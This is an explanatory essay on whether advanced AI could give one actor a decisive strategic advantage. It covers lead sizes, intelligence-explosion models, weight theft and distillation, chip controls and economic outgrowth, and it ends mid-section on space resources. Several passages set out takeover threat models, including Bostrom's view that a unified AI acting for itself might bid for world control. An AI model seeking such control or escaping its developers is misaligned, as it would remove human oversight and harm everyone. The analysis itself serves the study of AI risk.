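# Decisive strategic advantage from advanced AI, and political leaders' attention as a risk factor

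## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and where political leaders come in

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority so great that whoever holds it could take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether a single project to build very powerful artificial intelligence might end up dictating the future. The question at first interested mainly philosophers and a small circle of AI researchers, but it has since become a national security question. Heads of AI companies argue over it, and in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build such AI first. If the idea is right, a few political leaders will decide how to pursue the advantage, what to do with it and whether to limit it, and they may have to decide quickly, about a technology they understand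 poorly.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans in essentially all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in essentially all of it. The breadth matters because computers have long beaten people at arithmetic and chess without counting as superintelligent, as Yorick Wilks (2019) observed in a lecture critical of Bostrom. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research further. The statistician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965.

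### A capacity to dominate

According to Bostrom, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be much harder than destruction. For example, Russia and the United States can destroy each other, but neither can rule the other. The entry also says that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances, since a weapon that could have enabled someone to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today.

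A lead, ordinary military superiority or a large market share is not enough on its own to give an actor a decisive strategic advantage. A lead is the time by which one actor reaches a given AI capability before its rivals. A nine-month lead gives a company power only if the company can use that time to do something its rivals cannot later undo. Military superiority can fall short because a weaker state with a surviving nuclear arsenal can still deter conquest. As for market share, Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, that the copies of one AI program could together do more valuable work than all of humanity and still have many different owners, so nobody would control them all.

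The phrase "and other advantages" matters when people cite historical precedents. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that smallpox and large numbers of local rebels were responsible for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, answered that an AI attempting conquest would find local allies too. He may be right, but if allies and epidemics count as other advantages, the conquests are poor evidence that a technological gap is enough by itself.

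Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a capacity, whether or not anyone would use it. His main example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when he thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured threatening or launching a first strike to preserve the monopoly. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused. A commenter under Grace's guide questioned whether the United States had the capacity at all, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and a few atomic bombs might not have defeated it.

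In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale argues that the definition should include willingness, because an option no leader would ever take is hardly an advantage. For example, a terrorist group might accept a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity, but a democracy would not. He therefore requires both the ability to stop all rivals from developing stronger technology and a "plausible political will" to do it. This is sensible for comparing weapons, but because the definition includes will, we can no longer ask separately what a leader who had the ability would choose, and on what information, as we can with Bostrom's narrower definition.

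### The singleton, and who might hold the advantage

A holder of the advantage might use it to create a "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone had reason to obey and enforce. A singleton could therefore come about by agreement, without anyone holding a decisive strategic advantage. A holder of the advantage could also decline to create one.

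Bostrom saw benefits in a good singleton, chiefly that it could end arms races and other problems that independent states cannot solve among themselves. The danger is that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. When one state among many ruins itself, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene or overtake it, and better ideas can come in from abroad.

States are the most obvious candidates to hold the advantage, alone or in coalition. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) adds trading blocs that dominate through economic growth without attacking anyone, and rates a single company as a less likely holder than a country, "but strikingly plausible". The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's guide, was more doubtful about small groups. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with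 better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the tools are extraordinarily better. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Even that would only match $10 trillion of ordinary spending, which Christiano called a modest fraction of world output. A company with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump by the same arithmetic, so the objection becomes somewhat weaker as AI budgets grow.

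The people who build a technology may not be the ones who control it. The scientists of the Manhattan Project worked under the US military, which answered to an elected government. Bostrom expected that if a government saw an intelligence explosion coming, it would take over any promising project on its territory. So a president could end up holding a decisive strategic advantage that a company created.

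The last candidate is an AI system acting for itself. Bostrom thought such a system would be more likely than any human organisation to use a decisive strategic advantage. Governments rarely risk all their territory for a chance to gain more, and people who plot to seize power have to fear each other. If sixty people in a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. A single unified AI system would have no internal rivals to fear. It might also want unlimited resources, in which case it could consider a risky bid for control of the world worthwhile.

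### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts published expert statements into three camps. The "dominance doctrine" camp expects the first actor to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The "extinction doctrine" camp expects much the same pace of progress but thinks humans will lose control of the system, so that nobody wins the race. The "replacement doctrine" camp expects AI to take over a great deal of human work while states and economies continue in recognisable form. The four authors work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, so they are not neutral in this debate. Their classification is still useful for identifying where the camps disagree. The first two differ over whether the builders can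 keep control, and the third differs from both over how far AI will change the balance of power.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a clear example of the dominance doctrine. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In other passages, collected in a 2025 preprint by Amadori and colleagues, he expected the military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. He was less certain about timing, but thought it plausible that a lead of a few months would be decisive if AI research accelerates itself very quickly. Much of the argument depends on that condition, because without an intelligence explosion a lead of a few months would stay small.

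In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were ...". They doubted that rivals would let any nation reach that position. As Pimpale summarises their argument, states that believe superintelligence would give such an advantage have every reason to sabotage the leading project before it succeeds, and AI development is currently easy to sabotage.

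Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made a milder claim, which falls well short of complete world domination. He hopes that a coalition of democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", which he has called an "eternal 1991". Amodei's views also show that the categories overlap. Amadori and colleagues cite him for the dominance doctrine, but they also treat his essay on the benefits of AI as an expression of the replacement doctrine. He has also put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%, a figure that includes misuse by people and states.

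In politics, the claim usually appears as talk of a race. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. A country can dominate an industry while other states remain independent, so the phrase alone does not commit anyone to Bostrom's idea, but describing AI development as a race may. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a race needs a finish line, and that nobody speaks of a race for GDP. A decisive strategic advantage would be that finish line. Without one, the side that comes second can catch up later, so losing is much less frightening.

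### From a lead to a decision

The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, has four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it confers a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that others are racing too. The assumption about sole control packs several claims into one. Unpacked, and with the final choice added, it becomes a chain:

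1. One actor's lead in AI grows large enough to matter.
2. The lead lasts, in spite of imitation, theft and the sale of the technology abroad.
3. The actor converts it into military or economic power.
4. That power survives whatever rivals do in response, including nuclear retaliation and attacks on the project before it is complete.
5. Someone with authority decides what to do with the result.

The probability that every step happens is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are five steps, counting a decision to dominate as the last, and that each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is then about 17%. At 90% a step, it is 59%. Sceptics can therefore find each step fairly likely and the conclusion unlikely. Believers can reasonably reply that the later steps may be much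 more likely than they look in isolation, because an intelligence explosion strong enough to widen the lead would probably also speed up the design of weapons and of defences against retaliation.

Political leaders are named only in the last step, but their decisions affect every step. They decide whether to fund a national project or restrain private ones, whether to restrict chip exports and guard laboratories against spies, and how fast the army adopts what the laboratories produce. They also send signals that a rival government uses to judge whether an attack is coming, and they interpret the rival's signals. Leaders' attention means the time, information and deliberation that those with final authority give to these decisions before making them.

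One way to assess how much this attention matters is to treat it as a "risk factor", which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, as something that raises the probability of a catastrophe without being one itself. His leading example is war between great powers, which need not end civilisation but would make several of the things that could end it more likely. The size of a risk factor, which may be small, is the amount by which the danger would fall if the factor went away. For leaders' attention, that is the probability of catastrophe given the way leaders decide now, minus the probability if they gave these decisions as much time, information and deliberation as they realistically could.

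There is some reason to think the risk from political leaders' attention is not trivial, because mistaken beliefs can do damage even if advanced AI would not give any state a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that states have an incentive to wage preventive war if they believe AGI would give an adversary such an advantage, even if they are wrong. Amadori and colleagues describe a related hazard in which one government holds the dominance doctrine and takes extreme measures to stop another's AI programme, while the other regards AI as an ordinary technology and sees only an unprovoked attack.

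Leaders may also fail to act on a correct warning because it never reaches them or because they do not believe it. Bostrom recalls that to interest Franklin Roosevelt in the atomic bomb, Leó Szilárd had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter asking the president to look into it. Roosevelt did, but according to Bostrom he still doubted that the project was workable or important even after it had reached full scale.

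## How large a lead in AI could become before rivals catch up

How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI improves while the lead lasts. Bostrom compared the frontrunner's lead over its nearest follower with the time needed to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If that transition takes decades, a project six months behind will go through nearly all of it alongside the leader. If it takes a few weeks, the leader may finish before the follower has begun, so a lead of months could be decisive. Christiano was sceptical of small groups taking over the world, but he wrote in the comments under Grace's guide that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. If changes were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

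### The same delay at different speeds

If two actors follow the same path L months apart, and capability on that path doubles every D months, the leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's.

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Four-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1x | 1.6x | 4x |
| 2 months | 1.4x | 4x | 64x |
| 1 month | 2x | 16x | 4,096x |

A four-month lead in AI is fairly minor when progress is slow but very large when it is fast.

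One common measure of AI progress is effective compute, the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year. Together, these imply that effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, doubling in a little over three months. At that pace, a four-month lead today means having roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times a rival's effective compute. Data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so this estimate could be well off.

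The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Four months of progress would be five or six points on this index, according to the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. A four-month lead would be noticeable but hardly overwhelming, at about a third of the gap between those two models.

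Public comparisons can understate a developer's lead, because outsiders can usually test only released models. A company could keep its best model in-house for months and use it for research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that tracking a very rapid acceleration would require evaluating the most powerful systems companies use internally. Without such access, a rival government would have to guess how large the lead is.

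Even an accurate ratio of AI capabilities does not measure relative power. Having 16 times the effective compute does not give a country 16 times as many ships, and armies may be slow to adopt what AI laboratories produce. The improvement may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is most likely to accelerate first in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, while messier work lags behind. The research organisation RAND distinguishes a temporary head start in AGI from lasting dominance, which arises only if deployment and reinvestment keep widening the gap.

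### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that gradual progress in AI does not rule out a decisive strategic advantage. Many people who expected gradual progress thought it did. Like Christiano, they expected technology to spread, and they thought rivals only slightly behind could combine against the leader. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to gain such an advantage.

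Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. No state ever had a thirty-year lead over all its contemporaries, because several great powers were always close to the most advanced and kept each other in check. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of it would take between four months and three years. He thought it plausible that an AI project could gain a lead of that length.

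He needed to explain how it could do so without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish them or keep them private. A project can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones. Since every project benefits equally from public work, the frontrunner only needs more private discoveries than the next project. He doubted that leaks and spying would speed up 10- to 100-fold along with the technology, because they depend on people and institutions. For example, the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also noted that investors often fund AI companies for years without a profit, so the frontrunner would not have to sell its discoveries immediately.

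In the scenario Kokotajlo drew from this, a leader starts one year ahead and leaks cut the lead to six months. He compares those six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own speed-up factor gives only 5 to 50 years. Much of that range falls short of the thirty years he thought were needed.

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, and he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, "My original argument was wrong". If a project has 300 private ideas and its rival gains access to 100 new ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months.

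Whether this happens depends on where the faster progress comes from. If every project keeps all its discoveries private, the delay between them stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second remains three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks greatly.

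Shared progress shortens the lead, L, along with the doubling time, D. A four-month lead at a six-month doubling time gives a ratio of 1.6. If progress becomes six times faster and the lead shrinks to about twenty days, the ratio is still 1.6. It reaches 16 only if the leader stays four months ahead throughout the speed-up, which requires the speed-up to come mostly from work that rivals cannot use.

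Grace had made a similar point in 2014. Until an AI system does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible if progress was unevenly spread. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain such a lead. That number comes from intuition, but I think the model is right to focus on how much of the frontier's progress stays private.

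### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

If AI systems did most AI research, more of the progress might stay private, because a company could keep its best AI researchers on its own computers and decide who used them. Automating the research would also shorten the doubling time. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends heavily on how much AI systems would speed up the development of better ones.

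Eth and Davidson argue that once AI can do all the work of AI research, a company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. Better software alone could then drive the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work, which could slow the loop.

The return to research, r, measures the balance between the two. Doubling the total research effort doubles the software's efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. In a simple version of the model, where doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the research that AI systems do, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, even with a fixed stock of chips. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the next three take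 about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If r is 0.8, the next two take about 7.1 and 8.5 months, and progress gradually slows.

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which in their model means that progress accelerates. They conclude that the first systems able to automate AI research fully could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model may take months. They think both obstacles would slow progress but could be overcome, partly because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

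In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year or less, and about a 40% chance that it would fit into four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% for one year and 10% for four months. If three years of progress fit into four months, a rival four months behind might be behind by what used to be three years of progress. If the old pace was one doubling every six months, that gap is six doublings, or a ratio of 64.

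These probabilities depend on inputs that the two researchers had to guess. They assumed an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate, and room for software efficiency to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The simulation does not test these assumptions. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data behind such estimates are weak and the models misspecified. Existing estimates give a substantial probability that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but Ho and Whitfill think only targeted experiments will do much to settle the question.

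AI companies have since reported more direct signs of feedback, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them. Anthropic staff surveyed for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of AI research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

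All these figures come from companies that sell the models. Some measure lines of code or compute spent, which are inputs to research that a laboratory can increase without speeding up discovery by as much. A 2026 survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times, though those workers were also judging themselves. Still, the reported gains are rising, and they are probably not all marketing.

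Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power. In their model, three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
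2. The proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The response of that index to more efficient algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5.

The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. To estimate its actual value, they spread the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably lower. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

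The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year once all parts of training are counted. If we put that into their formula and change nothing else, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so their 9% would mean the feedback is strong enough. If staff are also three times as productive instead of four, the estimate falls to just under 7%, and the feedback is again slightly too weak. The return would also be lower, and the threshold higher, if OpenAI's hundredfold increase means that research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year. The evidence favours their answer for now, but I would not rely much on the size of the margin.

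Eth and Davidson's conclusion is compatible with this, because it concerns AI that can do all of AI research. Today people still do part of the work, and a shortage of human input can slow everything else. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback from AI improving AI with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use, which determines whether a small improvement grows or fades from one generation of AI to the next. In the model, feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the feedback is still too weak. A government could therefore act too late if it waits for a visible acceleration, or wrongly conclude from rapid progress that the explosion has begun.

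### How rivals catch up, and what slows them down

The easiest way for rivals to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. Leading laboratories once published most of their best techniques, but Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the key algorithmic ideas were increasingly proprietary, and he expected laboratories to differ more as a result. Some companies still release the weights of powerful models (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough hardware can run those models and build on them.

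Followers can also copy a model without its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Ordinary paid access may be enough, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention recent accusations that developers had done this. They also cite the view that scaling computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. If that is right, a leader has to keep spending more to stay equally far ahead. Withholding a model stops rivals from distilling it, but the leader also loses sales.

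It is uncertain how long a company could afford to withhold its best model. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment, which supports Kokotajlo's point that they can survive without selling everything they invent. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect that, if progress still requires more computing power, even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue growth and therefore further expansion. A government could remove this pressure to release models by covering the company's costs.

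Theft of the weights would erase more of a lead at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, on which a company at the highest level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at levels 2 to 3 and think the companies are very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. If a rival can steal each new model a month after the leader finishes it, the rival's best model is never much more than a month behind. At a one-month doubling time, the leader's advantage in models is then about 2 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 for an undisturbed four-month lead.

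A rival that steals a model's weights still needs the chips to run millions of copies and the skill to train a successor. The Soviet bomb project is a reasonable precedent for how long a state can take to use what its spies steal, although copying a model file is much easier than building a plutonium industry. AI could also change how often theft succeeds, and nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

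Rivals can gain unwritten knowledge by hiring the leader's researchers. Kokotajlo argued that a coalition of followers would find it hard to pool their research, because he thought AI progress depended heavily on a few exceptional people talking face to face. But if so much depends on a few people, one of them can take a good part of the lead to a rival by changing employers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that talent still moved between leading laboratories and between countries. They took this as a sign that governments were not yet racing, since they would expect such movement to stop in a real race.

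Chips are harder to copy than ideas, so export controls affect the size of a lead. How much they affect it depends on whether better algorithms work equally well on small and large amounts of computing power. Suppose capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. A leader with 100 units of each has a capability of 10,000, and a follower with 50 of each has 2,500. If the follower steals the leader's algorithms, its capability doubles to 5,000.

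Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues indicates that algorithmic progress has so far helped mainly at large scale. In their extreme illustrative model, algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them. Capability equals training compute multiplied by the level of algorithms or the amount of computing power, whichever is smaller. The follower in the example would remain at 2,500 after stealing the algorithms, because it lacks the chips to exploit them. Reality is probably somewhere between the two models, so chip controls should make stolen ideas less useful but not worthless.

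Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. A country cut off from new chips would have a strong reason to search for algorithms that work well on the chips it already has. Chip controls could therefore slow a rival for some time but also push it towards methods that make the controls less effective.

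### A threshold or a long distance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it more plausible that a decisive advantage depends on a large lead over competitors than on reaching a certain level of AI first. An actor might need AI at level 30, for example, when competitors have level 15. Very advanced AI might easily dominate a world that has only today's AI, yet fail to dominate a rival whose systems are slightly worse. In their view, the common idea that the first actor to reach AGI would win assumes that some level of AI gives its owner power over everyone below it, including those just one level down.

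Suppose each level in the lead formula is a doubling of capability, and an actor needs to be 15 doublings ahead. That takes a lead of seven and a half years if capability doubles every six months, or fifteen months if it doubles every month. An actor only four months ahead would need a doubling about every eight days. The 15 levels are an arbitrary example and a level need not be a doubling, but if the required distance is large, the leader must be very far ahead in time or improve extraordinarily quickly.

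Davidson and Houlden's estimates suggest how likely the second route is. At the old pace of one doubling every six months, three years of progress is six doublings and ten years is twenty. Only the ten-year case would cover 15 doublings, and they put the chance of that much progress within four months at about 10%, assuming AI can already automate AI research. If six doublings were enough, the chance would be about 40%. The answer therefore depends heavily on how many doublings are needed, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

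Thresholds might still matter, because some military tasks are close to all or nothing. Finding all of an enemy's missile submarines is very different from finding most of them, and a small improvement in AI could conceivably make that difference. Kokotajlo's steamship example is a milder case. A single generation of ships made the previous one nearly useless, but no country gained control of the world because other great powers soon had such ships too.

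The other reason is that fully automating AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. An actor that did so four months before its rivals would have no immediate power over them, but its doubling time might fall so sharply that it was many levels ahead by the time they caught up to full automation. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that relatively small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in capability. I think this argument is the best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, though it holds only if the acceleration lasts long enough.

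A lead in AI may not last. Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck can make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improves that process until it needs no computing power, the other half remains, so overall efficiency can at most double. The leader would gain that one doubling and then stall, and a follower on the same path would catch up after the original delay. In general, a leader that slows down loses its advantage even if rivals only repeat its steps, so it has to use the advantage or make it permanent before they catch up.

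Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to remain in control of the AI, which is hardest when systems improve very fast and developers have little time to test them. The leading company or government is therefore most likely to lose control of its AI during an intelligence explosion fast enough to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It could slow down to reduce that risk, but it would give up part of its lead.

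## Whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country with a temporary lead in AI might make that lead permanent by growing until every other economy was tiny beside its own. It would not have to attack anyone or break any international rule. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in a 2025 essay for Forethought. He set aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, and he described his conclusions as speculative and tentative.

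### Growth that keeps accelerating

Davidson writes that in recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size, so one that is eight times as large as the other today will still be eight times as large in a century.

AGI could end this stability by allowing countries to turn output into labour. A rich country can build more factories today, but it cannot build more workers. Once AI systems and robots can do all cognitive and physical work, a country can spend its output on more of them, and they will produce more output to spend. Davidson describes the resulting growth with this equation:

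Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is the time in years, and k is the strength of the feedback. In such an economy, the percentage growth rate is k times the current size, so an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate.

Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
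| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The larger economy starts growing at 2% a year and the smaller one at 1%. By year 49, the larger is growing at 100% a year and the smaller at about 2%. Both economies follow the same path fifty years apart, like Kokotajlo's two cars, but the larger one has reached the steep part. The equation gives it infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow before then.

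Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it. He thinks technology could eventually allow output to double within weeks, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Getting past half of world output

The equation treats each country as if it grew alone. If countries trade freely, each benefits from the others' output, so its growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

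Davidson also finds it plausible that the United States could produce more than half of world output without its allies. He writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times the current 25% share would be 200%. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 73% of the total.

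Britain's rise may have been smaller than this. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870, a threefold rise. His figures show an eightfold rise only if the count starts around 1500. If the United States repeated Britain's rise from 1700 to 1870, it would end up with just over half of world output, barely past Davidson's threshold.

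Britain also failed to keep its industrial lead, although it tried to stop its technology from spreading. It banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but Samuel Slater left for America in 1789, having memorised how to build cotton-spinning machines. American and German industry eventually overtook Britain's. An early industrial lead can therefore multiply a country's share of the world economy without making that share permanent.

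Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others for essential goods. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and the machines that print them come from one Dutch company, ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output to a third everywhere. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. Recovery would take about 48 years if output doubled every 30 years, but 19 months if it doubled every year. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a deal that preserved its advantage.

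This reply assumes that everyone loses equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and its output falls to a third of its previous level, while output elsewhere falls only to two-thirds. The leader would then have about 43%, and the other countries could outgrow it. A supplier like ASML could also refuse the leader's terms and wait for a second AI developer to catch up. If that took only a few months, the supplier might lose little by waiting.

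### Copying and betrayal

Technological diffusion is the objection Davidson finds most convincing and is least certain about. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. Physical products are even harder to keep secret, because a rival can buy a robot and take it apart.

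The leader would also have strong commercial reasons to share. AI can supply cognitive labour, but production also requires factories, raw materials and, at least at first, human physical labour. Most of these are outside any one country. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use German factories to build better robots. If several American companies compete to sell this advice, the German companies may keep most of the profit. The first generation of advanced robots would then be spread around the world, and each generation would build the next in the same places.

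A leading country determined to outgrow everyone else would have to block many of these sales. This would make it poorer in the short run but raise its share of future output, a tradeoff few companies would accept voluntarily. Davidson also thinks that many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies and making the whole world poorer for the sake of dominance. He suggests it could still happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to control the government and economy, or if a bloc led by the United States or China shut out its ideological rivals. American export controls on AI chips are already a step towards such a bloc.

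The members of a bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would have to fear each other, as people who plot to seize power together do, because a majority of them could later outgrow the others in the same way. People who foresee this may prefer not to try. Davidson replies that some groups would accept the risk, that AI might help them make binding promises, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop parts of its own country from splitting off. He finds the last two the most convincing.

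However, the reply about governments works only for a single country, and only a bloc already has more than half of world output. An American-led bloc would have to rely on shared ideology or binding promises, and its smaller members would have good reason to worry about being next. Some might prefer to keep trading with countries outside the bloc.

Davidson's final condition is demanding because it requires a country or bloc to have more than half of world output, accept lower output for a while, act as one and keep its technology from spreading. He still thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made this effort, but he does not know whether it would.

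### Unclaimed resources in space

A country could also outgrow the world by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could capture the rest, and had enough raw materials, might increase its output by a factor of a billion.

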